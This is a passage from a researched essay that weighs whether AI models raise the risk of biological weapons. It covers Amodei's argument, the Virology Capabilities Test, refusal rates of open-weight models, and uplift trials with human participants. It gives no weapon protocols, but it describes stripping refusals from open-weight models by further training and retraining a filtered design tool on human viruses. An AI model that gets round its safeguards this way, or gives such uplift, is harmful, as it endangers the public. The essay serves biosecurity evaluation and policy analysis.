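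The third way, a weapon so simple that unskilled people could make it, offers the best argument that superintelligence is required. No one has shown that a weapon this simple can kill on a large scale. The Rajneeshees' method was simple, but it killed nobody. An AI would have to find something that scientists in weapons programmes missed in decades of well-funded work, and that might take an intellect far beyond theirs.

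Present design tools have not done this. In one experiment, researchers had a drug-discovery AI model search for toxic molecules instead, and within hours it listed tens of thousands of candidates. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded that nobody had made any of them, and that drug companies know how often an idea that looks promising on paper fails years later. A long list of possible weapons also doesn't help someone who cannot make the ones already known. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

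Even a superintelligence might be unable to tell from theory alone whether a simple design would work for unskilled people. It might need experiments, and their speed would be limited by how fast living organisms grow. Much depends on how well biology can be predicted without experiments, and nobody knows that. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said she would worry less about a laboratory assistant than about a technology that made biological agents behave predictably outside the laboratory, though she thought other obstacles would remain. If that is possible, a specialised biological design tool might achieve it before any general superintelligence exists.

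## The argument that released models are enough

People who think released models are enough usually claim that AI has lowered one barrier to making a weapon of mass destruction, the lack of skill, not that it has removed every barrier. They observe that many people want to commit mass murder but could not make such a weapon, while those who could make one hardly ever want to. Released models supply part of the missing skill, including advice when an experiment goes wrong. Most attempts would still fail, but even a small rise in the chance of success matters when one success could kill thousands or millions. They also argue that safeguards will not cover every model that can give this help, so some attackers will get it.

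The best-known version of this argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His worry is common in the industry. He and senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter warning about AI-derived biological weapons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios calls a man-made plague plausible but not likely.

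In his essay, Amodei asks what would happen if everyone had "a superintelligent genius in their pocket", and much of what he writes about motive and ability concerns that future. He is more cautious about present models, which he thinks are approaching, or may already have, the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon from start to finish. He also thinks that, without safeguards, they are nearing the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process.

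So Amodei stops just short of saying that released models are enough, but he clearly rejects the view that superintelligence is required. He says that only a model far more capable than any that exists could greatly speed up the creation of "mirror" organisms, which he treats as a different danger. These would be built from reversed versions of life's molecules and might spread because nothing on earth could digest them.

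### People who want to kill and people who could

Disturbed people can carry out a school shooting because it takes little skill. Releasing a plague takes much more, and Amodei thinks the people who have that skill are usually the least likely to do it. His example is someone with a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. If he is right, ability and motive are negatively correlated, and a model that gave ordinary people a virologist's ability would break that correlation.

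About 25 years ago, long before today's chatbots, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups without large facilities or rare materials. No small group has yet done anything on the scale he feared. Amodei, who quotes Joy, considers him too pessimistic but surprisingly prescient.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is hard to reconcile with a negative correlation between skill and the desire to kill. Amodei replies that only skilled people will succeed at an attack that takes great skill, however rare they are among those who want to kill. He predicts that less able people would join in if AI lowered the skill required. His reply doesn't account for educated terrorists who use guns and ordinary bombs, which take much less skill.

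According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This supports the claim that few people have both the skill and the motive. But the argument also depends on how many unskilled people would choose a biological weapon if they could make one, which nobody has estimated well. In the cases with published details, attackers known to have consulted chatbots chose guns and ordinary explosives.

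Amodei calls this gap between what models could do and what bad actors would do with them the best objection to his view. He gives several reasons a killer might avoid biology. The attacker might infect himself, he could not easily choose his victims, and the weapon does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, which may demand more patience than most of them have. Amodei also mentions that mass murderers copy one another, so serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became common later, without any change in technology to explain the shift.

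He still thinks this is weak protection. The methods popular among killers can change, and ideologically motivated terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will spend a long time preparing. The copying he describes could also make things worse, because one successful biological attack might inspire others.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist is more likely to succeed with a model's help than an untrained person is, and needs much less of that help. Chan and colleagues add that insiders can bypass the checks that would stop a stranger. Released models could therefore be enough for a trained attacker even if they never give a novice a virologist's skills. But such people are rare, so this version of the argument no longer involves the large number of potential attackers that made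 Amodei's version alarming.

### How much a small rise in the odds matters

Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might already be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Whether that is alarming depends on how likely success was without the models.

Suppose ten people a year try to make a weapon that would kill a million people, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented. On average the attempts would kill 1,000 people a year:

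10 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

If AI doubles each person's chance, the average rises to 2,000 deaths a year, though 9,998 out of 10,000 attempts still fail. If the starting chance were one in ten million, doubling it would raise the average from one death a year to two. Amodei gives the multiplier without a starting chance, so readers cannot tell from his figure how large the added danger is. He would presumably answer that nobody knows the starting chance, and that assuming it is tiny would be reckless with millions of lives at stake.

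The effect also depends on how the help is spread across the work. If a process has ten independent steps and a person has an even chance at each, he would complete all ten about once in 1,000 tries. If a model raised his chance at every step to 60%, he would complete them about six times in 1,000. If it raised his chance at only one step to 60%, his overall chance would improve by just a fifth. And if he had no chance of completing one step, such as obtaining the material, help with the others would make no difference.

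*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models of its day did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access alone. It also found no detailed theory or evidence connecting better access to information with a greater risk of harm across the whole chain, from planning to release. Amodei disputes the comparison with the internet. He says that search engines never provided all the necessary know-how, and that by the end of 2023 models were clearly going beyond them on some steps. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the paper's first conclusion is a poor guide to current ones. The second holds up better, because tests of a model on several steps still don't measure its effect on the whole chain.

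### RAND's reply on tacit knowledge

Anyone who argues that released models supply the missing skill has to answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that the crucial skill cannot be written down. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives the fullest answer. Chan and colleagues cited it for the claim that tacit knowledge barriers are overstated.

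Brent and McKelvey first look at people who did difficult technical work without formal training. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive in 2011. They also review past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, and argue that these tasks can be described in text. They use such cases to list "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a language model can describe, from acquiring materials to carrying out procedures.

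Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. In their June 2025 preprint, they also argued that the usual tests overlook how much AI can help people who are already skilled.

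The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined amateur can teach himself enough hard chemistry to make an explosive from instructions, and he did it before chatbots existed. It is weaker evidence that an amateur could grow a virus the same way, because instructions help less in biology, as Danzig found in studying Aum Shinrikyo.

The conversations with the models are limited in a different way, because they are evidence only about the quality of the instructions, and good instructions were not enough for the Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk. Brent and McKelvey also asked the questions themselves, whereas a novice might not know what to ask or notice when an answer was wrong. Still, if the models' guidance was accurate in 2024, critics can no longer argue that models get the details wrong. They have to show that a beginner would still fail with correct, interactive advice.

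Amodei compares a model's help to technical support. A support worker cannot touch the customer's computer, but he can ask what is on the screen, suggest a fix and try another if it fails. Stepnogorsk's written protocols did not allow this kind of exchange. A model that could fill the visiting designers' role would supply some of what the protocols lacked, but the designers could also see and handle the equipment.

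### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known evidence that models can give this kind of advice is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting. SecureBio describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of nearly six. Sixty-eight experts submitted over 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57.) Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

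This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out general methods from molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas where they said they were most competent. They could use the internet, according to Transformer, and averaged 22.1%, about half of o3's 43.8% on the whole test. The claim that o3 outscored 94% of them comes from a separate comparison, in which SecureBio compared o3's score with each virologist's on the questions that virologist had been given. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten the median virologist in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published the comparison.

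The scoring is strict, so an average of 22.1% doesn't mean the virologists were incompetent. In the standard format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct one and no others. If a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, he would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22). Someone who judged each statement correctly 87% of the time would score about 43%. So o3 could have scored twice as high as the experts with an advantage of only about nine percentage points on each statement.

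SecureBio has another explanation for the gap, which it compares to the wisdom of crowds. The answer to each question is the one several virologists agreed on, and individual virologists often disagree with that consensus. A model trained on papers, online forums and patents has in effect absorbed the views of hundreds of specialists. If this explanation is right, o3 was better than most individual virologists at predicting what virologists would agree on. That is useful to someone whose experiment has failed, provided the consensus is correct.

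Scores have continued to rise. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold between models released in November 2022 and those released by April 2025. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, much newer than o3, scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, so errors in the test may account for some of the remaining gap to 100%. It becomes harder to tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong as models score higher.

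A written test does not measure whether someone with the model's advice can handle the samples, avoid contamination or keep cells alive for weeks. Chan and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model can carry out an experiment from start to finish. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, likewise calls the gap between AI's computational abilities and physical laboratory work a significant constraint in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). The test also begins after a person has got far enough to have a specific problem. SecureBio concedes that asking about such a problem takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to that point.

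In 2025, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model as good as they were would help in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains in productivity, but none was using one for their work. Habits have probably changed since then, but this suggests that people can be slow to use help that is already available, and would-be attackers may be no quicker.

The Virology Capabilities Test still provides some evidence about weapons. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published question sets like this one are easier to interpret than the other tests AI companies run, because outsiders can usually read sample questions and judge what a score means. The test gives good reason to think that models can advise a working virologist, so it supports the version of the argument about skilled attackers better than the version about novices.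 Trials with human participants show more directly what novices can do with the advice.

### Models that anyone can run and modify

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on their own servers, where they can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it in private. They can also train it further, which can remove its tendency to refuse. The developer cannot see what they do or take the model back.

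Amodei says that since mid-2025 Anthropic has used a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. It accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. Other companies have similar systems, but nothing requires them to keep paying for them, and Amodei fears that competition will tempt some to stop. Even if all these companies kept their safeguards, the safeguards would not apply to open-weight models running on someone else's computer.

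How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) allows a rough comparison on virology. The company, which publishes open-weight models, tested its Beam model and 12 others on 107 text-only questions from a revised Virology Capabilities Test. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, Beam scored 52%, and at least six of the 13 exceeded 50%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions.

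o3 set the test's record in spring 2025 with a score of 43.8%. Open-weight models passed that score in at most about a year and a half, and their best score is now close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 54%. The real gap could be larger than these scores suggest, because Reflection AI's figures leave out the questions with images, which make up most of the test, and come from a later version of it. The gap may also be larger on harder work. Axios points out that the leading closed models are much more likely to have the computing power to create something new, rather than explain what virologists already know.

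The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. If open-weight models are a year behind, the safeguards give governments a year to prepare vaccines, improve detection and tighten checks on companies that sell biological materials. If the lag is close to zero, the safeguards give them almost no time, because an attacker can use an open-weight model instead. For practical virology knowledge, current evidence suggests that the lag is closer to zero than to a year.

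Reflection AI also ran a newer SecureBio test, which covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. All 13 open-weight models beat the human reference score. Beam scored highest at 61%, compared with 31% for experts answering questions in their own areas.

Many of these models also answer dangerous questions without modification. SecureBio has written 398 high-risk biological requests that a model ought to refuse. In Reflection AI's tests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam refused 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. The test counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong or incomplete, so these figures measure how often the models answer but not how useful the answers would be. In a small planning exercise that Reflection AI ran, 17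 of 20 beginners working with open-weight models scored zero.

Running a capable open-weight model is harder than opening a website. Beam has about 500 billion weights and, even compressed, would need around 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. An attacker could rent the hardware, but that takes money and some technical ability, and it leaves records. Removing a model's refusals also takes technical ability, though one capable person could do it and share the modified model with many others.

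Developers could instead leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, so that there is no dangerous knowledge for a safeguard to protect. Chan and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a biological design tool trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then trained the model further on such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. The filtering made misuse harder but did not prevent it. Many other design tools are just as open. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

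Reflection AI argues that releasing Beam adds little danger, partly because comparable open-weight models already exist. This is a reasonable claim about marginal risk. But the next developer can make the same argument for a slightly better model by pointing to Beam, and the developer after that can point to the slightly better model. Each release might add almost no danger while the abilities available to everyone keep growing. Safeguards could therefore fail overall even if the judgement about each release is sound.

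### Why no attack has happened yet

No public evidence links AI to a mass-casualty attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. In early 2026 Transformer reported that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened, and Amodei writes that people have used language models in attacks, but not biological ones. The Tumbler Ridge shootings, among the deadliest cases involving a chatbot, did not involve a weapon of mass destruction.

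The absence of mass-casualty biological attacks since the models were released is only weak evidence that released models are not enough, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI and little time has passed. Suppose that without AI, a biological attack killing at least 100 people would happen on average once in 20 years, and that two years ago released models doubled the rate to once in ten years. If attacks occur at random at a steady rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). Two years without an attack would then have a probability of about 90% if AI made no difference and about 82% if it doubled the rate. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that AI made no difference at 52.5%, up from 50%.

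The same two years are stronger evidence against bolder claims. If released models had made attacks ten times as frequent, or one every two years, the chance of seeing none would be only about 37%. Someone who initially thought a tenfold increase and no effect were equally likely should now be about 71% confident of no effect. Two years without an attack would also be strong evidence against a claim that released models let almost anyone carry one out, unless hardly anyone wanted to. But Amodei estimated a doubling or tripling. At these invented rates, the world would have to go about 60 years without an attack before the evidence favoured no effect over a doubling by 20 to one.

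Two years may also overstate how long attackers have had. Amodei dates the substantial help to mid-2025, and he expects making a biological weapon to take weeks or months even with a model's guidance. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but thinks the risk adds up across millions of people over a few years. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before the one by Bengio and colleagues, also noted that governments and companies keep key evidence about malicious actors and their technical difficulties confidential. A foiled plot might never become public, or might be reported without any mention of AI.

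Supporters of the argument can explain the lack of an attack by rare motives, slow preparation, working safeguards or secrecy. Each explanation is reasonable, but supporters should be uneasy that their argument can fit any number of years without an attack. If motives are rare enough to explain why no attack has happened, that rarity also makes a future attack less likely, and supporters cannot then claim that many people would attack if they had the skill.

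Failed attempts would be better evidence than successful ones, because there should be many more of them. If released models were drawing new people towards biological weapons, police should be arresting amateurs with half-finished projects and long chat histories well before anyone succeeded. The published cases so far mostly involve guns and bombs. That is modest evidence that would-be killers still prefer simpler weapons, though their preference could change quickly if one of them succeeded with another kind.

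## What trials with human participants show

To estimate how much AI would help an attacker, researchers give it to some volunteers, withhold it from others and count how many in each group complete a harmless task. Real attacks don't allow this comparison because nobody can rerun them without AI. The largest such experiment in a physical laboratory found that AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly change how many beginners finished the work. Experiments with written plans and computer-based problems have found large gains from models of about the same age.

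### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial randomly assigns which participants get the AI. If participants could choose, the most motivated might pick the AI and then succeed because of their motivation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits nobody measured, so the AI is the most likely cause of any difference too large to be due to chance.

The comparison group has ordinary internet access but no AI. Anthropic chose this comparison in its own trials because the internet is the most accessible alternative.

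Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a harmless task that needs similar skills. The more closely the task resembles the real work, the more researchers can infer about weapons from the results.

Before the trial starts, the researchers also register a primary endpoint, the one result that will decide the question. A trial allows many comparisons, and by the usual standard each has a 5% chance of looking significant even if AI has no effect. With five independent comparisons, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If researchers could choose the endpoint after seeing the results, they would often find a significant one by chance.

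### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology than most people.

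Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use both the internet and the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a sample of RNA. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The instructions gave each task's goal but no method, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

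The primary outcome was whether a participant completed three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Together, these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four.

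The AI group did better in some other respects. In that group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but the researchers made several comparisons and did not correct for this. The AI group also succeeded with the cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA.

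Because so few people finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks and accounted for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint. But its results are consistent with the step-by-step record, and together they suggest that AI probably helped a little.

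In the same model, the estimated gain on the whole sequence of three tasks was only 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the tasks were independent, a gain of 1.4 times on each would multiply to 2.7 times (1.4³). One likely reason for the lower estimate is that people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others.

The participants' opinions are consistent with a small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

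The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, funded it along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. AI companies have an interest in a finding of no effect, but the funders had no authority over the design. Advance registration and blind judging also made the result hard to bias.

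### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Active Site had expected many more participants to succeed than did. From pilot simulations, it assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the sequence. With 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it was real. This chance is called the trial's *statistical power*.

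Forecasters and specialists were also too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 of them what the trial would find. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

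When successes are rare, a trial needs far more people. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 to 80% power. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.0044 ≈ 320

The trial had fewer than a quarter of that number. Hong and colleagues tested only for benefits from AI, which would lower the number needed to about 250 per group, still over three times what they had. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

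The trial does not rule out that AI helped. Its 95% interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so AI could have doubled the success rate or made people much less likely to finish. A five-fold increase is very hard to reconcile with the result, because a trial needs fewer than 50 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 25%. The result is good reason to abandon the belief that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into competent virologists within two months.

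Detecting a small effect, such as a 1.4-fold increase from a base rate of 6.6%, would take over 1,600 people in each group. Giving people longer to finish would be more practical. If that let a fifth of the internet group complete the sequence, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling.

### Trials of plans and computer work

In earlier trials, people wrote plans, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. In a 2024 RAND red-team study, 36 participants, from novices to experts, played attackers and planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. Chan and colleagues report that RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was also not statistically significant. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because later models are much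 more capable. RAND's participants also used public versions of the models, which refused some requests.

Anthropic got a different result in a 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4, which it published in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The participants came from two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric. The institute found no comparable trial from any of the six other developers it assessed.

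*Claude 4*, a summary of the system card, reports that the internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 percentage points. The ratio is the widely quoted 2.53. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a ratio of 1.70. Because so few people took part, the 2.53 figure is very imprecise. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio would be 1.3 (50% against 38%) or more than six (76% against 12%).

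Doubling a plan's marks also doesn't necessarily double its chance of success. A plan can earn 63% of the marks and still have no chance of success because it contains a mistake that would ruin the attempt. At about the same time, Amodei said that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success, which is a similar range. If he was relying on trials like this one, he had evidence that plans were improving, but not that attacks would succeed two or three times as often.

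In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with PhD biologists. Those who used it wrote virology plans with 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but a single critical failure could stop the work.

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and exercises that are relevant to biosecurity and can be solved at a computer. Most of the researchers worked for SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten participants without a scientific background answered short questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 could program, and most of them did a single longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up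 to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' average rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the virologists' average. The novices also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. However, the short-question results come from only ten people.

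Novices did no better with AI on one long virology exercise, scoring 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for this exercise, and they suspect this removed the need for AI's help in finding information. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding and interpreting the right source. Some model refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions make this result less reliable than the others.

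### Why the results differ

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different tests. The headline numbers are also different kinds of ratio. The laboratory trial's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, Anthropic's 2.53 of average marks and the 4.16 of odds.

The laboratory trial and the computer study are the most useful to compare, because both tested novices and offered many of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The age of the models therefore cannot explain much of the difference in results. The kind of task probably explains much of it, because people in a laboratory still have to carry out the work after getting a correct answer, whereas a computer task is finished at that point.

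That seems to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge, but two findings complicate it. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Specialists had expected beginners to find this hard without a teacher. The group also favored YouTube, which suggests that video can convey some of what written instructions leave out.

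The other finding concerns DNA assembly, at which most participants failed. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, so their failures seemed to come from poor laboratory skills. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND then compared chat transcripts with laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 had asked for extra pieces of DNA and later used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of them also used a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

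Choosing the pieces is a computational problem, so many participants made mistakes before manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The 41% may overstate the participants' ability, since those who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest, who might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, the trial is weaker evidence that hands-on skill is a barrier than its headline result suggests, because part of what stopped people was bad advice, which better models can correct.

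Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Four new models came out during the trial, according to METR, and far more capable ones have appeared since. Nobody has published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The result therefore shows how much AI could help beginners in the summer of 2025, and the effect could be larger now.

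How well people use a model matters too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who used them, so the novices were either failing to get the models' best answers or overruling them. But among the laboratory participants, neither the amount of text exchanged with AI nor the number of images uploaded predicted who would succeed at growing cells.

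METR suggests that trials may understate what models can do in the real world, because users improve with practice and other developers build tools around a model. But the laboratory trial was easier than an attack in that participants had a working laboratory, all the materials and no need for secrecy. These advantages raised both groups' success rates, so the ratio between those rates could be higher or lower for a real attacker.

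Experts might gain more from the same models because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Google and Anthropic have challenged experts to get dangerous help from newer models. Transformer reports that models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices with flattery, missing details and poor strategic judgement. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that professional researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory work than with work on paper.

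No published trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists do dangerous kinds of work in a physical laboratory. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because trained people are the attackers many biosecurity specialists fear most. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

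### What the trials mean for the three claims

Defenders of the strict precondition view can cite the laboratory trial as their best experimental evidence. Giving novices access to models that beat most virologists on a written test did not increase the number who could complete the work. But the trial gives no reason to think that only superintelligence could change this. Participants lacked, among other things, correct advice about which pieces of DNA to join, and a moderately better model could supply it. The result also applies only to beginners working alone, not to trained groups.

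The usual argument for the strict view would be greatly weakened if a repeat of the trial found that a quarter of the AI group finished, compared with about 5% of the internet group, or if AI clearly improved the physical work of trained biologists. Neither result would refute the view's prediction about deaths.

The trials are consistent with the capability-threshold view if the threshold is above the models of mid-2025. But the laboratory result is evidence against setting it at the ability to beat most individual virologists at written troubleshooting. The AI group had o3, which met that standard, and the trial did not show serious uplift to novices. Defenders of the view can propose a higher threshold, but they should specify it before the next trial. It would then count against their claim if a model well below that threshold produced a large gain, or if success rose steadily from one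 generation of models to the next with no jump.

A jump in the completion rate might not prove a threshold either. A person with a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks would complete all three about 6% of the time, close to what the trial found. If better models raised that chance to 60% and then 80%, the person would complete all three 22% and then 51% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the primary endpoint might think that AI had suddenly become useful, even though the chance of completing each task had risen by 20 percentage points each time. Future trials therefore need to record the result of each task as well as the final outcome.

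The gradual view fits the laboratory results best, because it predicts small gains like those Hong and colleagues estimated. This is weak support, since their interval also includes zero and some negative effects. The gradual view would lose support if models improved greatly over a series of large trials while the success rate stayed flat. Detecting small gains in a rare outcome takes thousands of participants, so a fair test would have to rely on steps that many of them complete.

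Forecasters do not expect the results to change quickly. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters again after they learned the outcome of the trial. These forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the effect of AI the first time and may have overcorrected. They also thought that a five-fold gain in the laboratory would only about double the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

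## Where AI developers place their danger thresholds

AI companies release new models every few months and have to choose safeguards for each one without waiting for a decisive trial. Many have therefore published rules that state which precautions they will take once a model has a given dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such rules in 2025. The best-known rules, those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do not make superintelligence a condition for serious danger.

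### Who gets help, and to do what

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "tracked" level for significant harm and a "critical" level for severe harm. A member of the research group GovAI writes in a post, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that both levels concern attackers with low to medium resources, and complains that Google never explains the difference between "significant" and "severe".

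| Level | Who gets help | To do what | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Adds safeguards against misuse before release and tightens security |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself with connected equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or (for the model alone) make a regulated or new biological one | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
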